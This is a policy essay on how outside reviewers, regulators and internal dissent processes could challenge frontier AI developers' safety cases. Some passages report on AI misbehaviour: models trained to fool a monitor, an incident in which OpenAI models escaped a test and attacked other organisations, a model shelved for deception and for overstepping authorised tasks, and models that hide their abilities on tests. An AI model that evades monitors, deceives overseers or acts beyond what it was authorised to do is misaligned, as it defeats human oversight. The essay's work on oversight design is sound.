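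Accenture's other business is also a problem. Under the forum's letter, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture earns money by helping organisations adopt AI, so it may get work when a client decides to use Claude. Whether that breaks the condition depends on contracts the public can't see. Irwin notes that private firms in the United States already audit companies' accounts, but under a supervisory board that can punish them, and AI has no such board.

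Safety engineers from aviation, rail or nuclear power are the most promising source of reviewers who are both experienced and independent, because they have spent their careers reading safety cases and have fewer ties to AI developers. In the DeepMind review, this kind of expertise helped the team notice the missing hazard log and the vague system description. But engineers used to preventing accidents naturally think of accidents, and DeepMind's case was about deliberate harm, so they need a colleague who knows how models deceive people.

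### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could reduce the need for human reviewers, and some tasks already require AI. In the Hugging Face investigation, one person would have needed about four months to read the 1,300 transcripts at half an hour each, and another 21 months to read the 1.2 million message-board entries at ten seconds each. The investigators had six days on site, so they had to rely on AI agents that Charnock and colleagues describe as "often-unreliable".

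The analyst was unreliable, and Ottenheimer points out that it was also an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and that OpenAI donated the credits to run it. The investigators acknowledged that their method could fail if that model deceived them. They could have avoided this by using another company's model, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its confidential records. A model with public weights, running on OpenAI's own computers, would have been a reasonable compromise if it was capable enough.

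Criticising an argument is a different task from reading records, and the best public example of an AI system doing it is Claude Mythos 5's review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair, but they don't show how many other good criticisms it missed.

Researchers could easily test an AI reviewer directly by planting 20 faults in a sound safety case and counting how many it finds and how many false objections it raises. Both numbers matter. If the system finds 18 of the faults but raises 400 objections in total, and an expert needs half an hour to check each one, the checking takes 200 hours. That is more than a month's work, and over a quarter of the four person-months that a full review was supposed to take.

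METR's 2025 progress report describes experiments on AI monitors that give some idea of what could go wrong. A model worked on a PhD-level problem in one science while trying to convince a monitor that it was working on another. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning were highly effective when the problem required reasoning, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for fooling them. But when researchers trained a small model specifically against a monitor based on GPT-4o, which was perhaps 25 times larger, the small model learned to fool it.

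The same thing could happen to a safety case. A developer might run each draft past an AI reviewer and revise until the objections stopped. Some revisions would fix real faults, but others would only change the wording enough that the reviewer no longer objected. An outside team using the same AI system would then find nothing. Outside reviewers should therefore use a different system from the developer's, or at least keep the instructions they give the system private.

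*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests using AI to summarise material too sensitive for the reviewers to see. That could widen access, but the reviewers couldn't check the summary against the original. AI assistance is most useful when a person can verify the result quickly. If a system reports that the filter was off on 14 August, a reviewer can check that day's log. But if it reports that 1,300 transcripts contain no sabotage, someone has to read many of them to know whether to believe it.

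### Strict rules and a small pool

Conflict-of-interest rules tend to exclude the people who know the most about developers. AVERI accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of AI companies, and Brundage told Fortune that these employees "know where the bodies are buried". But METR refuses donations from AI companies' employees.

Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the existing rules are far too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a revolving door between evaluators, their funders and the industry. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce, and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's funders. None of this is improper, but it makes three organisations less separate than they appear.

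*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the forum's own standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it is too lenient about family and friends. The pending offer is the most serious of these gaps and the easiest to close. A reviewer negotiating a salary with the company under review has an obvious reason to judge it favorably, and a rule barring such reviewers would exclude very few people at any one time.

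Rules about past employment exclude many more people. As an invented example, suppose 100 people are qualified to review safety cases, and 60 of them left one of the five developers within the last two years, 12 from each. Barring those 60 from all reviews for two years would leave 40 people. Barring them only from reviewing their former employer would leave 88 for each developer. Either group could fill the 20 posts needed for periodic reviews if it had the right mix of skills, but neither is large enough to fill 120 posts.

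The narrower rule would still let a former OpenAI employee who owns OpenAI shares review Anthropic's safety case, and that person might gain if a harsh review delayed Anthropic's next model. They should have to sell the shares first. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods both before and after someone works as a reviewer, and the one afterward may deter recruits more.

Teams can relax the independence rules for only some members. A former employee of the developer could explain how its training works and where to look, while colleagues with no ties to the developer decide what the evidence shows and sign the review. An engineer from the nuclear industry would be well suited to signing, because few of them have personal ties to Anthropic.

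## Government institutes and regulators as challengers

Governments can legally require a developer to hand over documents, while private reviewers such as METR can only ask for them. Governments also know things about weapons and attackers that private reviewers do not, and some can keep a product off the market. But they recruit from the same small pool of specialists as private reviewers, and politicians may want a model released for reasons unrelated to its safety.

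In the chatbot example, a reviewer with legal powers could order the developer to hand over the messages in which the testers decided to drop the textbook questions. A regulator who remained unconvinced could forbid the release, whereas METR could only publish its objections.

Classified knowledge could also help government reviewers choose what to test. If intelligence officers know that most groups that tried to make a certain weapon gave up at the same step, a government biologist could check whether the chatbot helps with that step. The developer's biologists might have thought it too minor to test. The AI Security Institute's 2024 essay *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives national security knowledge as a benefit that only state evaluators can offer.

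However, developers would find it hard to answer a secret objection. If the government cannot name the step it tested, the developer learns only that the chatbot failed, and can neither fix the problem nor dispute the test. At least a few of the developer's staff would therefore need security clearance.

### What the British and American institutes test

By 2024, the British institute had published results for four language models and tested several others before their release. It looked at whether models could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, how they affected people's beliefs and wellbeing, whether they could act alone in ways that limit human oversight, and how well their safeguards worked.

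Some of the institute's tests are question sets that a computer can grade, and in others an AI agent tries to find a hidden "flag" in a practice computer system. The institute also compares people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Such a comparison would show whether the chatbot makes an attacker more capable, which neither of the developer's failure rates measures.

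To save time, the institute began with automated tests, which took one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If a result was worrying or surprising, it spent another one to two weeks on tests with more human effort, and then, if necessary, several weeks on intensive work by experts. The weakness of this system is that the better tests are run only if the quickest ones raise a concern. If a model did badly on the automated tests because someone had prompted it poorly, or because it was hiding its abilities, the experts might never test it. The institute acknowledged that the lighter tests might miss dangers in this way.

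All of this work tests models and safeguards, and AISI considered the science too young for its tests to certify that a system is safe. Its work on safety arguments was more tentative. In 2024, it planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, and to attack the sketches informally to find gaps. Two developers and several research groups had joined the work. Attacking sketches is good practice for reviewers, but no release depended on them. AISI does not appear to have published a review of a developer's whole safety case. It tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies.

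The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on agreements. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and has renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. The consultancy EY describes them as voluntary and says an executive order later formalised the opportunity for review before release.

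In August 2026, the White House reviewed a new testing framework with leading developers but did not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Only a select group of companies would know the details, and they could choose whether to take part. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its release, and the threshold the government uses is classified (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

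On the British institute's 2024 timetable, two weeks of automated tests and two weeks of standard ones would leave only two of the thirty days for intensive work. A second team could read the safety argument during those tests, since METR drafted its review of the Opus 4.6 report in two weeks. The American agreements, as Axios describes them, cover evaluations of models, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the government also reads the safety arguments.

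The government has good reason to keep some of the framework secret. If it published its most dangerous test questions, attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. But an attacker would gain very little from knowing who carries out the tests, whether the testers read the developer's safety argument, or what happens when a model fails.

The government's own aims may also influence its tests. The renegotiated agreements reflect directives from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI action plan. EY reports that the administration shelved an earlier draft of the executive order after White House officials and industry raised concerns about its effect on innovation. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members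 (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

An intelligence chief could bring classified knowledge to the testing. But an administration that wants American companies to win the AI race has a reason not to find fault with their best models. No public evidence shows that politics has changed a test result, though secrecy would make such a change hard to detect.

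### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's reviews have a legal basis in the AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

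Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access these evaluators should have, including to the model's written reasoning, some of its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safety measures. Members of the public have far less access.

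The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer must also have no control over the evaluator's conclusions, and their contract must protect that independence. METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 would not fit this definition well, because Anthropic could edit METR's summary of them.

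There are two exemptions. A developer needs no outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one after reasonable efforts, which may be a real difficulty when there are so few. It also needs none if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model that already counts as safe. To show this, the developer has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
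- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk.
- It knows of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

This exemption should rarely cover a developer's leading new model, which will usually score higher than the last. But it could let a series of small improvements through. Suppose each new model scores 2 percent higher than the one before, and the developer compares only those two and treats the increase as minor. The tenth new model would score about 22 percent higher than the original (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22), and no outsider would have tested any of the ten. The Code's instruction to developers to allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty should make this less likely.

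Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators test the model but are not asked to judge whether the developer's whole argument is sound. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, is better placed to do that because signatories must send it a Model Report on each model's risks. An official could ask for the evidence behind a doubtful claim in the report and, if the answer was poor, use the Commission's legal powers. The Code gives the AI Office what it needs to challenge a safety argument but does not require it to do so.

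An early draft gave the AI Office a larger role. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reports that the draft named the office, alongside private evaluators, as a possible tester of models before release.

### Three American state laws

California and New York mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, enacted that December and later amended, require large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations with heavy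 industry influence.

Illinois will require annual audits of developers of the largest models if they and their affiliates together earn more than $500 million a year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

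The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. It can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

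The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material failures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with any redactions it considers necessary. The state agency and the attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy. However, another clause exempts unredacted copies from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to hold some.

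This audit checks whether a developer complies with a framework it writes itself, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended.

The audit covers everything in the act's section on frameworks, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. To check compliance with this ban, an auditor would have to ask whether the developer's claims about risk were reasonable, which means examining the argument for them. For example, an auditor who had read Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration might ask whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading.

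Nobody has tried this reading, and a cautious auditor could record only that it found no false statements. The penalties may not worry a developer much either. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the audits cover, and $3 million for a later one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for four layers of protection. The company sets controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them too, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

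The outside check may be more demanding than a compliance audit. If the chatbot's filter ran all year but missed half of the dangerous answers, the auditor should report that the control did not work, even though the developer followed its procedure. But the auditor checks only the controls the company chose. The accord does not ask anyone to look for dangers those controls do not cover, or to dispute the company's view that the remaining risk is acceptable.

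The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that hires a friendly auditor, or none, faces no penalty under the accord beyond embarrassment.

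The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Legal force | What an outsider must do | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to comply with the binding AI Act | Test the model, unless an exemption applies | Disclosure to the AI Office and independent testing |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Nothing | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Nothing | Disclosure |
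| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Audit compliance every year | Disclosure and compliance audit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Assess whether the company's controls work | Audit of controls |

None of the five requires anyone to challenge the developer's argument. Suppose the chatbot's safety case does not cover an attacker who splits a weapons project into fifty harmless-looking questions. In California or New York, the developer could publish a summary that omitted this attack. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the developer had followed its framework, and an auditor under the accord could confirm that the filter worked. An evaluator under the European Code might find the attack, but only if the tests included projects spread over several days.

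### A regulator with its own reviewers

The most direct way to fill this gap is for a regulator to employ people who challenge safety arguments and to have the power to refuse a release. Nuclear regulators already work roughly like this. Charnock and colleagues propose a weaker arrangement for AI, in which assessors inside a company take serious problems to a government body if the company's own governance has failed to deal with them.

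A regulator could compare developers with one another, which a reviewer working for a single company cannot do. It might notice, for instance, that one developer had not tested for the fifty-question attack when four others had. It could also demand the evidence behind a claim without worrying that the developer might not invite it back.

The salaries would be a small expense for a national government, but few governments could match METR's pay for technical staff, and even METR cannot find enough people. Delay would be a bigger drawback than the salaries. If a regulator had to approve every new model and took three months over each, some models would be out of date before release.

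The regulator is most likely to fail by approving arguments it does not have the staff to examine. Its approval would still carry the government's authority, and the developer could point to it after an accident. A minister who wants a model released can also put pressure on officials more easily than on an outside nonprofit. Giving the head of the regulator a fixed term and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons would help with political pressure, but not with the shortage of experts.

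### Licensed private reviewers

The state could license private reviewers instead of doing the reviews itself, check some of their work and withdraw the licences of those who do it badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports a version of this by proposing to accredit auditors. Illinois has adopted a weaker version. Its act requires auditors to be competent and independent but not licensed, and does not require the state to repeat any of their work.

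This arrangement needs fewer officials. If private reviewers carried out 60 reviews a year at four person-months each, the state could repeat one in ten from scratch with only two full-time posts (6 × 4 = 24 person-months). Developers would pay for the reviews, preferably through a common fund. Private reviewers could pay higher salaries than the civil service and move staff between companies as models came out.

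The state should assign reviewers and set their fees, as in the Gujarat experiment, so that developers can't pick lenient ones. Even then, the state can only discipline a reviewer it can do without. If four firms had licences and one did bad work, withdrawing its licence might remove a quarter of the country's review capacity, and the state would be tempted to give a warning instead.

Licences could also push reviewers towards compliance audits. An official can easily check whether a review firm followed the required steps, but it is much harder to judge whether the firm thought of the right danger, so firms would learn to be good at what the state checks. The state could reduce this problem by occasionally giving firms a safety case with planted faults and publishing how many each one found.

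### A public body that argues the other side

A third possibility is a small public body whose only duty is to write the strongest case against each developer's safety argument. Someone else would read both and decide. Many American states have a consumer advocate with a similar role, who argues against the power company when it asks the regulator for an increase in electricity prices.

Schwenk's findings on devil's advocacy give this idea some support, but Nemeth's experiments suggest the body should hire sincere sceptics and let them say which of their objections they believe.

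A review that found no problems would also be more informative if such a body conducted it. If a capable team with full access and a strong incentive to object finds only weak objections, the argument is probably fairly good.

A body set up to challenge safety cases would need the same evidence as the people who wrote them, so a law would have to give it access. It could be small if it challenged only the cases for the most dangerous models. Six people could spend four months on each of three cases a year, which is more time than the outside team had for DeepMind's scheming safety case. The decision-maker would also need enough expertise to judge between the two sides, so this body could not replace a regulator altogether.

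A government body that challenges safety cases is most likely to fail because people stop listening to it. If it objects to every model, it will be right about some of them, but busy decision-makers may treat all its reports as a formality. It could also fall back on objections that apply to every safety case, such as the claim that testing can never prove a system safe. To avoid this, it should rank its objections by seriousness and say what evidence would answer each one. Even then, a government that finds the objections embarrassing could cut the body's budget, and few voters would notice.

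A government can combine designs. Licensed reviewers could check the facts in every safety case, and a regulator could call in the opposing body when a model is unusually capable or the argument is new. Illinois could start without creating a new body. It could amend its law so that the annual auditor must also give the strongest reasons to think the developer has underestimated the risk, and the developer must publish a reply.

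## How a challenge changes a decision

Even a correct objection may not change a decision. Months before OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked other organisations in 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not doing enough about security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives ignored the warning and told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. An email is easy to ignore because nobody has to record an answer to it. British defence projects keep issues logs, in which an objection stays open until someone deals with it.

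### From objection to decision

The log entry below is invented. It is about the chatbot from the earlier examples and the attacker who splits a weapons project into fifty harmless-looking questions. The judge is a board member with an outside adviser.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision at stake | Public release, planned for 1 June |
| Objection, 6 April | The top claim covers single requests only. In the reviewer's trial, 3 of 10 split-up projects produced usable help with a weapon. |
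| Severity | Reviewer: critical. Developer: significant. |
| First answer, 20 April | The filter blocks at least 99 of every 100 dangerous answers. |
| Ruling, 27 April | Rejected. The filter reads one answer at a time, and none of the fifty is dangerous alone. |
| Second answer, 18 May | A new monitor reads each user's questions over 30 days. All 40 projects in a new trial failed. |
| Ruling, 25 May | Accepted in part. The developer may admit verified universities on 1 June but must delay the public release and rewrite the top claim. |
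| Status | Open. The reviewer will test the monitor again in July. |

The log keeps severity grades from both the developer and the reviewer, so that the developer can't decide alone that every objection is minor, nor the reviewer that every one is critical. The reviewer also checks the fix, since the developer has an incentive to consider the objection resolved.

The judge only partly accepted the second answer, because forty failures don't rule out a success rate as high as 7 percent. At that rate, forty projects would all fail about 5 percent of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055). To show with similar confidence that no more than 1 in 10,000 succeeds, the developer would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

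A developer that accepts an objection can respond in several ways, and this entry combines some of them:

- Correct the text: admit that the failure rates cover single requests only.
- Add evidence: run the trial with forty new projects.
- Narrow the claim: argue only that the chatbot is safe for verified universities.
- Restrict use: admit those universities and nobody else.
- Delay: postpone the public release until the monitor passes a larger test.
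- Stop: abandon the release, perhaps because the monitor keeps failing.

The developer can also reject the objection with reasons, for example by showing that the help reviewers called usable is in any textbook. Correcting the text, adding evidence or narrowing the claim makes the safety case more accurate, but it protects people only if the developer also changes the system or how people may use it.

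### Whether outside reviews came in time

A review before release can still prevent harm, but the reviewer has less evidence and the developer may have to delay the release. After release, the reviewer can see how the model behaves in public use, but customers already rely on it, so withdrawing it is more disruptive than delaying it would have been.

The table lists the main outside reviews of developers' safety arguments and internal controls completed by early December 2026.

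| Review | Before the decision? | Known change beyond the wording of a report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the Claude Opus 4 sabotage report, October 2025 | No, five months after release | Anthropic revised its threat models and some training, partly because of the reviews |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | No, after release | None |
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | Not tied to a release | Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses |
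| Review of DeepMind's scheming case, April 2026 | No, about a year after DeepMind published the case | None that anyone has linked to the review |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | No, after release | None |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Not tied to a release | None |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | No, after the incident | OpenAI tightened its controls, but the incident alone may explain this |
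| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | No, after Anthropic's report | None |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | No, after Anthropic's report | None |
| METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Not tied to a release | None |

All the reviews of a written safety argument came out after the developer had put the model into use. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, but it was evaluating the model, not a written safety argument.

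The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the case had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommends asking the developer to explicitly describe the decisions a case supports. Without that description, nobody can tell whether a review came in time to affect them.

The clearest practical change came from the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, in which the METR employee found specific weaknesses that engineers could repair. An objection to an inference is harder to act on, because the developer may need months of new experiments to answer it.

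No outside review is known to have delayed or restricted a release. METR agreed with Anthropic every time that the risk was low, which gave the company little reason to delay or restrict one. There is therefore almost no evidence of what a developer would do if a respected reviewer said that the risk was high.

In May, METR promised to review Anthropic's section on automated research again if the amended version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. This is a good way to follow up on amendments, because a developer that agreed to one and then published a weaker version would risk being publicly criticized a second time.

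Reviews could come earlier without adding months to every release. A reviewer could study the parts of the argument that change slowly, such as the routes to harm and the developer's monitoring, while the model was still in training. Only the review of test results would have to wait until the end, and about two weeks seems realistic for that final check.

### Advice, a duty to respond or a veto

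A reviewer who can only give advice has to persuade people who may already want to go ahead. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to publish their disagreements, but its policy does not require the company to answer them. Anthropic does promise to investigate when an employee reports a possible breach of the policy, document its findings and include the report in a quarterly update to the board. If an employee instead objects that everyone followed the rules but reached the wrong conclusion, nobody has to investigate, though the board should see the objection with the other internal feedback.

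If the developer has to respond to objections, it must write down why it disagrees with them. British defence projects work roughly this way. A bad reason may embarrass the developer later, especially if the danger turns out to be real. But the developer could meet this requirement with an empty answer such as "we have considered this point carefully", so someone outside its project team should judge whether the answer meets the objection.

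Who should settle a dispute depends on what it is about. An outside expert can decide whether a filter reads one answer at a time. But a board or a regulator should decide whether the public should bear the remaining risk, because expertise in filters doesn't settle that question.

OpenAI combines a duty to respond with a veto in its September 2026 guidelines on the safety documentation that should be required before frontier reinforcement learning continues. A Chinese summary, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

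1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and giving a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.

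The case can also fail after training begins. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should start a plan to pause every affected run. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

On paper, this OpenAI procedure is stronger than Anthropic's for Risk Reports, because the authors have to answer the dissent and the review comes before the training decision. It also goes further than OpenAI's procedure for safeguards, which lets the leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. But the veto belongs to senior managers, not the person who writes the dissent, and one of those managers, the research chief, may also be responsible for the run. OpenAI describes these as early guidelines that it has begun to apply and expects to revise.

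The procedure also depends on employees being willing to write a harsh dissent. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety employees OpenAI fired that autumn, had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Employees who are afraid may write milder dissents, whatever the reason for the firings.

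### The argument over a reviewer's veto

The case for a veto is that people under pressure to release a product can overrule good advice. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, proposes that four groups should all have to approve a potentially risky deployment, and that each should have a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency until people have had time to consider them. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had advised against launching but had no veto, and the people who decided were under political pressure.

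The example also shows how a veto can fail. When a few people can stop a launch, everyone who wants it to go ahead knows whom to pressure. The engineers worked for a contractor, and NASA officials said they would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, so its managers had something close to a veto. The managers withdrew the recommendation after NASA officials attacked it.

An AI reviewer would face similar pressure, with perhaps billions of dollars at stake. The developer could also appoint people who rarely object. A board or trust could reduce both problems by choosing the veto-holders, giving them fixed terms and requiring them to publish their reasons. METR would be poorly placed to hold a veto while Anthropic can end its access.

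Another objection is that a veto dilutes responsibility. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person who feels wholly responsible catches a fatal flaw 60 percent of the time. Three people working just as hard and independently would catch it about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if each relied on the others and caught it only 25 percent of the time, the three would catch it about 58 percent of the time (1 − 0.75³), slightly less often than one person alone.

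The training team may also take less care if it expects someone else to find its mistakes. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by recommending that the senior managers responsible for a run answer for its safety case and any incident response, including in their performance reviews (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). The veto-holders could also record their judgements before seeing one another's, which would make it harder to avoid individual responsibility.

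The remaining objection to vetoes is delay. If each of three veto-holders wrongly stopped 5 percent of sound releases, independently of the others, together they would stop about 14 percent. This is a serious problem if a veto is permanent. If a veto lasted only 14 days, while the developer answered and the board ruled, mistaken vetoes would delay sound releases by an average of about two days.

A temporary veto of this kind is probably the best option. It gives the reviewer enough power to get an answer, but not the final decision. The reviewer should be able to use it only for a critical objection, and should have to give written reasons. Otherwise, a developer in a hurry would learn to treat each veto as a routine two-week wait.

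### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best public example of safety findings stopping a release comes from a company's own tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

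OpenAI gave up a planned release of a major product, which shows that internal findings can outweigh a launch date. But the public accounts describe a model failing tests, and do not mention a dissent or a reviewer's veto. Managers may find it easier to act on a failed test than on an objection to an inference, because the company set the passing standard in advance and the result is hard to dispute.

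Failing a test for deception is also more reliable evidence than passing one, because a deceptive model might pass by hiding what it would do elsewhere but has little reason to fake a failure. OpenAI therefore had better evidence for holding GPT-6.1 than it would have had for releasing it after a pass. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Reviewers of that model should ask whether OpenAI fixed the behaviour or only trained the model to do better on the tests.

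OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. In the announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said that its largest planned run "remains on hold" while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links these steps to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

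These decisions came during intense public attention, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do in a quiet year. The change may last, though. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Escalation and the public reply

A reviewer whose challenge gets no answer, or a bad one, needs someone else to take it to. Charnock and colleagues list three options: a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and, if those fail, the government.

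The two OpenAI employees had already reached top executives, so only the board or someone outside the company could have overruled the decision. Going over an executive's head takes courage, but a deadline can make it less personal. If the developer has not answered a critical objection within, say, ten working days, the log could automatically send it to the board. OpenAI already wants training to pause when staff leave an urgent alert unanswered, and critical objections deserve similar treatment.

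A board can help only if it learns of the dispute before the decision and hears from the reviewer directly. If it reads only management's summary, it may not realise that the reviewer considers the answer to the challenge inadequate. Escalating the dispute to a government raises another problem, because one country's officials cannot slow developers elsewhere. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

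The public also needs to know how a dispute ended. In its public reply, the developer should list each significant objection and what it decided, including the objections it rejected. Charnock and colleagues also want regular progress reports.

Thirty days would be a reasonable deadline for a company's reply to an outside review. On Anthropic's timetable, the review should arrive within 37 days of the board receiving a Risk Report, so the review and reply would take up to 67 days. Even if the next report came out after only three months, Anthropic would have about three weeks to use its reply in that report. If Anthropic took 60 days to reply, the next report could come out before it had answered criticism of the last one.
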